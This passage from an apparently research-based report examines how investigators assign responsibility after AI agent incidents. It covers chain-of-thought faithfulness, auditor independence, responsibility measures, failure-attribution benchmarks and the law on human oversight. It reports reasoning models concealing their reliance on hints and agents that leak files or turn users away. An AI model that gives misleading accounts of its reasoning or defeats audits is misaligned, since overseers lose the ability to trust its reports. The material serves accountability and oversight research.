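Agents often leave an account of their reasons as well as their actions. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and some harnesses save it. If the email agent wrote that the recipient was an existing customer and was therefore allowed to see the invoice, an investigator may think she has found the cause of the leak.

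Researchers have tested whether such reasoning can be trusted by placing a hint in a question and checking whether a model that relied on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that this can happen because information in the prompt can shape the answer directly as well as through the written reasoning. When it does so directly, the reasoning may fit the answer perfectly without having led to it. According to *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), agents' plans and their reasons for using a tool can likewise be plausible justifications that did not determine the outcome.

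Stated reasoning still has some value. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but also that models can keep generating reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. An agent's written steps for reconciling a long invoice are therefore probably better evidence than its stated reason for a simple choice, such as whether to attach a file.

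An investigator reading an agent's reasoning might want to know whether the agent's stated decision follows from that reasoning, and whether its action matches the decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examines both in agents playing poker. The agents almost always made the move they had stated, with mismatch rates of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Their stated decisions followed less reliably from their reasoning. In one case, the agent put its chance of winning at 42%, restated a rule under which it should have raised the bet, and then only called. Such departures from a correctly stated rule made up about a third of the errors that Wang could classify for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

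Almost all of Claude Haiku's departures were toward caution, so they were not random arithmetic errors. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Poker is a narrow setting in which one can calculate a reasonable move, and the results may not carry over to office work. But they suggest that an agent's statement of what it is about to do deserves more weight than its explanation of why.

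An investigator can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. *Position* (2026) describes such a test. In the email case, she could replace the customer with a stranger and run the agent again. If it still attaches the invoice, the recipient's status was probably not the reason. As with tests of tracking, she would need to use the same model and settings and repeat the run several times. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses reasoning as evidence test whether it represents the model's decision process and report the result.

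An independent record of an agent's tool calls can show what the agent did, but not whether the information it read affected its decision. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) distinguishes a mismatch between an agent's stated and actual behaviour from a mismatch between its stated reasoning and its actual computation. If an agent reports that it checked the customer list but never opened the file, the record will show that the report is false. If it opened the file and then ignored it, the record will look the same as if the file had guided the decision.

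### Grading the independence of an audit

An auditor may also depend on the party it audits. Firms increasingly use AI agents to audit other agents, and these auditors may have the same weaknesses as the systems they examine. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, and who could have tampered with the evidence.

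| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two AI systems share | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own report |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service, with a different model family and vendor | Signed records that an outside party has witnessed |
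| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No learned component | Records from secure hardware that can prove which code produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

grade = min(control, shared components, evidence)

The lowest rating sets the score because someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one safeguard. For example, an audit gets a 0 if the auditor runs the same model as the audited agent and reads only that agent's own reports, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. A harness's own log would get at most a 1 for evidence, even with a hash chain, unless an outside party had witnessed it.

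Adding more auditors does not help much if they all share a blind spot. Suppose each misses 10% of faults, and 9% of faults would escape any auditor built on the same model. The chance that a fault escapes k such auditors is then

0.09 + 0.91 × qᵏ,

where q, about 0.011, is an auditor's chance of missing one of the other faults. Two auditors miss about 9.01%, and no number of them can get below 9%. Two auditors whose mistakes were unrelated would together miss only 1%.

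Ghanem and Al-Bander chose figures like these for illustration rather than measuring them. They calculate that an internal team using a second agent from the same model family, with logs from the provider, would report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Under other values they consider, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. Their value for the size of the shared blind spot is also an upper limit, because the data they used to set it are consistent with a much smaller one. It is reasonable to expect similar models to make similar mistakes, but a firm cannot use these numbers to decide which auditor to hire.

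The experiment by Dai and colleagues does not settle the matter either. As auditor, Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of the runs driven by the same model, and in 83% and 88% of the runs driven by other companies' models, so sharing a model did not visibly hurt its auditing. But the faults were bugs in the programs the agents had to repair, so the experiment did not test whether an auditor misses mistakes it shares with the agent.

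A single grade also hides large differences between audits. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, a regulator's auditor with a different AI model but ordinary provider logs gets a 1, and so does an internal team with a different AI model and the strongest evidence. If an operator rewrites the log, the regulator's auditor cannot detect it, while the internal team would detect and report it 60% of the time. Readers therefore need all three grades, which Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish. Good grades show only that an audit was independent, and the auditor may still have asked the wrong question.

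### What the approver understood and intended

Suppose the firm fixes all of this, so that every external email passes through the gateway, the authorization server has a complete log, outside parties hold checkpoints, and an independent auditor compares the records. The auditor finds a grant for an email that went to the wrong person. Someone signed in as Alvarez approved that recipient and that attachment a few seconds before the agent sent the email.

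Alvarez may have opened the attachment, recognised the customer's bank details and approved the email anyway, or may have mistaken the file for the harmless contract that had been on the screen a minute earlier. Either way, the records can show the same grant, the same delivery and the same hash. As with the missing 41st email, the auditor cannot tell from the records which happened. But here no gateway could supply the missing entry, because gateways do not record what a person understood. Zhao therefore lists the approver's understanding and intentions as things that even a complete set of records cannot establish.

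The same limit applies to the email with a confirmation but no grant. Alvarez may have believed that clicking "yes" was the approval the policy required, or may have clicked it to get around the policy.

Investigators can still infer a person's state of mind from circumstances, as they do in cases without computers. They can ask Alvarez, check what the approval screen displayed, and find out whether Alvarez had handled the same file before. If Alvarez messaged a colleague that afternoon that the bank details were on their way to the press, that message would be better evidence of intent than anything in the approval log.

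## From the sequence of events to each party's share

Suppose complete, undisputed logs show that an agent attached a file of bank details to an email, two employees approved the message, and it went to a stranger. The people involved can still disagree about how much each of them contributed, because a list of events does not determine that.

### When the but-for test fails

The usual first step is the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. The test works well if the firm requires both employees to approve each email. If either had refused, the agent could not have sent the email, so both approvals caused the leak. But if the firm requires only one approval and both employees gave theirs, either approval would have been enough without the other. Under the but-for test, neither approval then caused the leak, even though the agent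 could not have sent the email without at least one of them.

An election that one candidate wins 11–0 raises the same problem, since no single vote made a difference. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use it to introduce a measure that comes in degrees. They ask how much else would have to change before an act became decisive, and define the act's degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1),

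where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make it decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election k is 0, and each winning voter scores 1. An act that did not cause the outcome scores 0.

| Firm's rule | Who approved | k | Score of each person who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
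| Both employees must approve | Both | 0 | 1 |
| Either employee may approve | Both | 1 | 1/2 |
| Either employee may approve | Only one | 0 | 1 |
| A majority of eleven must approve | All eleven | 5 | 1/6 |

The scores in the first row add up to 2 and those in the last row to almost 2, so they are not shares of a fixed total. They are not moral shares either. An employee who wanted to leak the file and one whom a forged message deceived would get the same score. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. (How courts divide fault is a separate matter.)

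The result also depends on the order of events. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed, but it didn't, so he scores 0. Similarly, if the first employee's click released the email and the second employee clicked a moment later, the second approval did not cause the release. The first employee scores 1 or 1/2, depending on which hypothetical changes the model allows. In a log that rounds times to the minute, the two approvals would look simultaneous.

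Some evidence suggests that the measure matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility within a group. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted those judgements better than a simple but-for model did. The measure does less well when contributions differ in size. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses under the total, both people get the same score. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the acts, which is easy when comparing amounts of garbage but much harder when comparing a database permission with a click.

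### What the approver thought would happen

Responsibility in this sense ignores what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second measure, the degree of blame, as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected her act to have. It covers every situation she considered possible before acting:

blame = sum of (probability of each situation × her responsibility in it).

A firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame. None of them knows who has the live bullet. The marksman who has it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

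Suppose an employee's approval is enough to send an email, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the attachment is confidential. Her responsibility is 1 if it is confidential, because her click causes a leak, and 0 if it isn't. Her degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If a warning on the screen had raised her estimate to 90%, her degree of blame would be 0.9.

The click, the email and the harm are identical in the two cases, so a record of the click alone cannot distinguish them. The record must also include what the screen displayed. Even then, it supports only an estimate of the risk the person perceived, because people rarely assign a number to such a risk and may not read a warning.

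Her score also depends on what she expects other people to do. Suppose she puts the chance at 90% and thinks her colleague is as likely to approve as to refuse. If the firm requires both approvals, her click matters only if he approves too, so her degree of blame is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If either approval is enough, it is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2) = 0.675. Once both have approved, however, requiring both approvals gives her the higher degree of responsibility. Requiring a second approval makes each person's approval more decisive, but it also lets each of them claim to have expected the other to catch the mistake.

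An obvious objection is that this measure excuses careless ignorance. An employee who never opens attachments might put the chance of a leak at 1%, while a colleague who opens the file and notices something odd puts it at 30%. If both approve, the colleague scores thirty times as high. He accepted a greater risk by his own estimate, but the employee seems to benefit from not looking.

Chockler and Halpern answer that we can use the beliefs a person should have had. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor does not know about this side effect, so his degree of blame is 0 relative to his actual beliefs. A lawyer could argue that he should have known, because the medical literature documents the danger, and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs he would then have had.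 Chockler and Halpern add that legal theories have also considered the beliefs a person holds after the event.

This answers the objection, but someone still has to decide what the person should have known. If the firm told the employee to open every attachment and gave her time to do so, she should have known about the bank details, but if it allowed her eight seconds a draft, she could hardly have found them. It seems best to calculate both scores. A low score on her actual beliefs and a high one on the beliefs she should have had suggest carelessness, while two high scores suggest she knowingly took a risk. The second score needs different evidence, including her instructions, the time she had and the files she could have opened.

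### Locating the step that went wrong

These calculations can be made only after someone has identified the acts that mattered. An agent's run can have over a hundred steps, so researchers have tried to automate the search. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made its "decisive error".

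An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, only the earliest counts as decisive. This is a but-for test with a tie-break, and it has trouble with the same cases as other but-for tests, such as when two agents each make a mistake that would have ruined the task. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps also go right after a correction, so only the first mistake is decisive. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, let the rest of the run unfold after the correction, so neither mistake is decisive if the second agent would still have made its own.

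In 2025, Zhang and colleagues had language models read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrow it down by half. The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. By 2026 the figures were considerably higher. Liao and colleagues trace how information passed between agents, pick up to four suspect steps, and ask a model which correction would have made the run succeed. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small program on labelled failures to rank steps by their wording, and tests it on three other collections.

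| Failures tested | Number | Exact step found | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all | 184 | 14.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 58 | 32.8% | Liao and colleagues |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 126 | 50.0% | Liao and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, planted errors | 6,257 | 90.9% | Duan and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, natural failures | 218 | 27.1% | Duan and colleagues |
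| CatchBench, natural failures | 126 | 37.5% | Duan and colleagues |

Liao and colleagues' method identified the right agent in 74% of the hand-built failures and 67% of the others. On the hand-built system, it got two more steps right out of 58 than the previous best method.

The 90.9% is much less impressive than it looks, because the errors in Who&When Pro were inserted by researchers and can carry traces that a natural mistake would not. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the researchers added an error to successful runs and kept only the runs where it caused a failure, which makes the labels unusually reliable. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, the agent's written reasoning stops at the faulty step. Choosing the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time there. When Duan and colleagues tested their program on agent frameworks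 it had not been trained on, it found 49.0% of the errors overall, while always choosing the last step found 49.4%.

On natural failures, even the best of these methods pick the wrong step at least half the time. They can still help an investigator decide where to start reading. On CatchBench, the program's top three suggestions included the labelled step in 78% of cases.

These results also depend on what the record contains. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, which has fully observable traces. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), these traces include each agent's inputs as well as its outputs, and using them improved results by up to 76.5%. An agent's step, like a person's approval, is easier to judge when the record shows what information the agent or person had.

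The correct answer may be uncertain, which is part of the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured agreement between people using Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps but 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several valid explanations because there was more than one good way to do the task. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that a run may contain poor steps besides the one marked decisive.

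### Audita

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system that gives every party a degree of responsibility instead of naming one culprit. They designed it for groups of agents and robots, such as those in an automated warehouse. It needs three inputs. The first is a signed record in which each message identifies its author, the earlier messages it acts on and the effect its author intended. The second is a definition of the harm, such as a robot coming closer to a worker than a set distance. The third is a list of each party's duties, written so that software can check them. The analysis has five steps:

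1. Collect every message that leads to the harm.
2. Discard commands whose effects never reached it, such as an approval that came too late.
3. Grade the remaining causes with a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure.
4. Rerun the incident without each supposed cause, and report the cause only if the risk of harm falls.
5. Check whether each party broke one of its duties.

A party is culpable only if it helped cause the harm and broke a duty. Du and Chen show why causation is not enough. They programmed a malicious agent to issue a harmful command whenever an innocent agent's message was present. In 600 simulated incidents, this made the innocent agent a but-for cause of the harm, with a causation score of 1, but it was never culpable because it had broken no duty. Similarly, an email agent that leaked a file whenever a particular employee approved something would make her a but-for cause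 of the leak without making her culpable.

In one set of tests, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems. Du and Chen measured how far each method's scores were from the correct ones. Audita had an error of 0.159, even without access to the answers to the problems, compared with 0.223 for the best rival method and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. Much of Audita's advantage comes from its check of duties, without which its error was 0.408.

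The "correct" scores, however, come from the same definitions of causation and duty that Audita applies. The tests are good evidence that Audita calculates what it is meant to, but not that a court or an injured worker would accept the result. The same is true of its perfect results on simulated robot accidents, although Du and Chen based the types of accident on 42 public reports. Its result on 300 simulated accidents with no culprit is more persuasive. Audita named nobody, while the language-model judges named someone every time, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

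Du and Chen state three assumptions:

- **The incident can be rerun exactly.** This requires the same model weights and settings. With a model that another company hosts, the rerun provides only statistical support.
- **The parties influence one another only through recorded messages.** When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, though no innocent party received it.
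- **Nobody steals a signing key.** Otherwise a signature would not identify who acted.

Few investigators of today's agents will have such a record. On the ordinary logs in Who&When, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 41% of cases, and the language-model judges were right in 41% to 51%.

The list of duties may be even harder to supply. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, the culpability findings changed in 69.8% of cases, although the causes stayed the same. Software must also be able to check each duty from a party's own messages and the messages it acted on. It can check "approve before sending" this way but not "read the draft carefully", so Audita could not tell whether the employee who approved the email had been careless.

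### Many hands

Knowing what everyone contributed does not entirely solve Bovens's problem of many hands. Suppose a firm lets a committee of 1,001 people approve a risky use of its agent by majority vote, and they all vote in favour. Each member's degree of responsibility is 1/501. A firm could therefore lower everyone's degree of responsibility by adding approvers whose consent it does not need, without making the decision safer. Each member can truthfully say that his vote made no difference, but he can still be at fault for voting in favour without reading the proposal.

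Knowledge can be spread across people in the same way. Suppose a developer knows that the email agent combines information from different files, an administrator knows that the calendar contains medical appointments, and an employee knows that the recipient is an outsider. Each puts the chance of a leak at 2%, but someone who knew all three facts would have thought a leak almost certain. If each person's act was decisive, each has a degree of blame of 0.02, and nobody could tell from these figures, however they were combined, that the leak was foreseeable.

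An investigator could instead do the calculation for the firm, treating everything its members knew between them as what the firm should have known. The firm's score would then be high even though every individual's is low. This requires a record that brings the separate contributions together. Nian and colleagues note that when a harm results from joint behaviour, an auditor has to recover a network of interactions rather than a single chain. The calculation also raises the question of whose job it was to put the three facts together.

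### Failures to act

If nobody had that job, the most important factor may be an omission, which a log normally has no entry for. The but-for test is little help because too many omissions pass it. For example, the leak would not have happened if a passing colleague had glanced at the screen, or if the firm's lawyers had banned email agents. We treat an omission as someone's contribution only when that person had a duty to act.

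Audita applies this idea by adding an entry for each action that a party had a duty to take but did not, and grading that omission like any other cause. Du and Chen tested this on 74 simulated incidents in which a machine struck a maintenance worker because nobody had ordered it to halt before he entered. Every command given complied with the rules. Audita identified the missing order each time, while language-model judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the prompt listed the silent party as a candidate. Human labels may have a similar bias. In 58.7% of the Who&When failures, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate said nothing during the decisive error, and the experts had marked a different agent as responsible. This figure is rough because Du and Chen inferred the agents' duties from their role names.

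A deployer's failure to staff review is an omission of this kind. At the firm whose agents submit 120 changes a day, the only reviewer has time to verify 18, and she approves a harmful change without reading it. If a careful reader would catch four in five harmful changes, a full team of reviewers would have had an 80% chance of preventing the harm, so the failure to hire them has an expected degree of responsibility of 0.8. Her approval scores 1 because refusing would have stopped the change. Her score does not reduce that of the manager responsible for staffing.

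Neither the reviewer nor the manager could have predicted that this change would do harm. If one change in 120 is harmful, the reviewer's degree of blame for approving it unread is less than 0.01. But the manager could have predicted the overall result. In a month of twenty working days, the agents would submit about 20 harmful changes. One reviewer would stop two or three of them and a full team about 16, so understaffing lets through about 14 more. Scoring one incident at a time misses this predictable increase. Audita, too, covers only harms that occur at a definite moment, so it excludes the gradual loss of supervision that the secretary agent caused by turning students away.

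To assess the manager's part, an investigator needs the staffing plan, the forecast of how many changes the agents would submit, and evidence of who had authority to hire, none of which is in the harness's log. If the reviewer had asked for help and the manager had refused, their messages would be even better evidence, because they would show what the manager knew and when.

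## How law and courts judge records of oversight

Courts ask whether one side has proved the facts that a particular rule requires, rather than calculating a degree of responsibility for everyone who contributed to a harm. The rule also determines who loses if the evidence is insufficient. The same approval log can therefore be decisive in one case and nearly worthless in another.

### Whether a person really took part

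The best-known rule about human involvement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) quotes it as giving people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Ending a driver's contract or stopping a welfare payment would come under the article. The leaked email would not, because sending it was not a decision about the customer, but other parts of the GDPR cover the leak.

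The word "solely" gives firms a reason to put a person somewhere in the process, since the article does not apply if someone really took part. European guidelines therefore disregard merely symbolic involvement. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Those requirements resemble the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues expect of an overseer.

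*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes it as almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision. A court can avoid much of this difficulty by asking the firm for the proof. The GDPR supports this approach because it requires firms to be able to show that they comply with its principles.

### What Uber offered as proof

Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers claimed that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and that two of the team's employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, the court of first instance accepted this explanation.

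In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted that a human had intervened in only one of the four drivers' cases. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that, for the other three, Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver before making a final decision. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the remaining driver in person before deactivating his account, so the court found human intervention sufficiently plausible in his case.

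Uber's protocols were evidence of what its employees were supposed to do, much as an agent's settings are evidence of what it could do. The interview was evidence about one particular decision, but fairly weak evidence, because an interview by someone with no power to keep the account open would also have been symbolic. Figures on how many drivers the team cleared could have helped Uber more. If the team had investigated 1,000 alerts and cleared 200 drivers, its employees must sometimes have disagreed with the software. If it had cleared none, the software might have been excellent, or the employees might have accepted its alerts without question. Even good figures would not show whether anyone had looked properly at a given driver's case.

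On the same day, the court decided a related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, which gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". According to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, human monitoring again had to be more than a token act, and Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision. Both companies objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court replied that they could protect their secrets without withholding everything, and Metikoš reports that it wanted them to disclose the factors they had considered and the general weight of each.

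Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to solely automated decisions. A driver may need the information to show that the human review was not meaningful, but is entitled to it only if that is true. The Austrian data-protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. The Amsterdam court reduced the problem by expecting Uber to substantiate its review, but drivers still have no right to this explanation when a person actually decides their case, even with heavy help from an algorithm. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of the dispute over trade secrets in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that a company claiming such secrets must give the disputed information to the court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

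Uber was also fined €824,990,000 by the Dutch data-protection authority in August 2026 for decisions made between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 drivers in France, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervened when Uber suspended accounts for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently closed them for low ratings.

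Uber replied that it ended these policies years ago and now uses human reviews, according to Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber also denies ever automating permanent deactivations. A record of who closed each account, when and on what evidence could settle whether it did, but a description of Uber's current reviews cannot. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that there is no final court decision yet.

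### The British test

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote its rule on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Under the new Article 22A, as Chambers paraphrases it, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

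A firm that cannot prove meaningful human involvement has not necessarily broken British law, but it owes the person affected by a decision certain safeguards. These include information about the decision and a chance to contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a firm might avoid the safeguards by adding a nominal reviewer, even though software is in effect making the decision.

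The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published draft guidance on the test on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May and would inform the final version, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Chambers describes the regulator as expecting that a person must be actively and genuinely involved before the decision takes effect, and must have the authority to change it. The ICO's impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The Dutch data protection authority published guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* notes that the guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

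*Unequal Uncertainty* recommends logging how uncertain the model was, whether the system prompted the human to look more closely, and whether and why the human agreed. A record of those reasons would have been useful in Amsterdam, where Uber could not explain what its employees had contributed. But a reviewer can paste the same reason into every case, so a court would also want to know whether the reasons change when the facts are different.

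### 1.2 seconds per claim

The time spent on a review can cast doubt on it even if every case has a named and qualified reviewer. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx, in which software picked out claims whose treatment did not match a list of acceptable diagnoses and the doctors signed the refusals in batches.

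At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. The rate is an average, so a doctor could have studied a few claims and signed the rest unread, but at most one claim in fifty could have had a full minute of attention. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures and that, because the review takes place after treatment, it does not deny anyone care.

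Fast review is not unlawful in itself, but speed matters if a law or contract requires a doctor to consider each insurance claim. Patients argued that this was the case in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a class action in a California federal court. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true, so the ruling did not establish that the 1.2-second figure was accurate or that the reviews were inadequate.

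The doctors signed in batches, so before relying on the average, a court would also need to know when the software started timing and whether the doctors could have read the files somewhere else.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act tries to ensure that records exist before a dispute arises. Its main duties on logging and oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and others are part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary email agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would.

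| Article | Who has the duty | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign overseers with competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

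An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I (originally 2 August 2027).

Article 12 sets out what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it rarely specifies what they must contain. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, it requires logs to contain certain items, including the names of those who verified a match. It has no similar list for hiring agents, so a provider might comply with a log that omits what the recruiter saw before rejecting someone. The log may also be gone by the time the applicant complains, because firms can delete it after six months unless another law requires them to keep it longer.

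Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. In 2025, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, reached the draft stage at which national bodies vote. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In September 2026, Zhao described standards bodies as still drafting guidance on logging. A finished European standard would matter more in law than a draft, because once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. That presumption would concern the system's design, so it would not show that anyone used the logs or oversaw a particular decision.

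*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who must click "approve" for every decision can seem to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. Someone who monitors a system and can step in may protect people better than someone who approves everything it produces.

Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that a firm could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still make automated decisions under the GDPR. For example, if a recruiter has the training and authority to overrule a hiring agent but rejects everyone it ranks low, the ranking is arguably the decision. A certificate from the recruiter's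 training course would not show otherwise.

### When the record is missing

Laws deal with missing evidence by deciding who has to prove what. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Suppose a personal AI agent deletes someone's family photographs while tidying her computer. She has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but the manufacturer has most of the evidence. The directive helps her in several steps:

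1. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
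4. If the agent was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link, whichever she cannot prove, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, the safety rules in the third step include legal requirements to equip a product for logging. A manufacturer that leaves out a required log can therefore have to prove that its product was safe. The outcome is less clear if no law required a log. The manufacturer cannot disclose a record it never made, so the claimant may have to rely on an obvious malfunction or on the difficulty of proof.

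The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, so a customer whose bank details leaked would have to claim under the GDPR. He would need to show that the firm broke the regulation and that he suffered damage as a result. The firm could then escape liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event, which would be difficult with an incomplete log.

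American federal courts care more about why a record is missing. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information that it should have kept for a lawsuit, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party only if the judge finds that it intended to deprive the other side of the information. The firm in Zhao's example that lost an hour of server logs while moving its data would probably face only measures to repair the harm, if any.

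The rule also covers only information that once existed, so it does not punish a firm whose harness never recorded what an approver saw. This gives firms that expect lawsuits some reason to log less. Rules like Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act counter that incentive, but only for the systems they cover.

### Presuming that the computer was right

A presumption can also favour the party that keeps the records. From the mid-1980s, English law required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999 because it was a burden even when nobody had reason to doubt the computer. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

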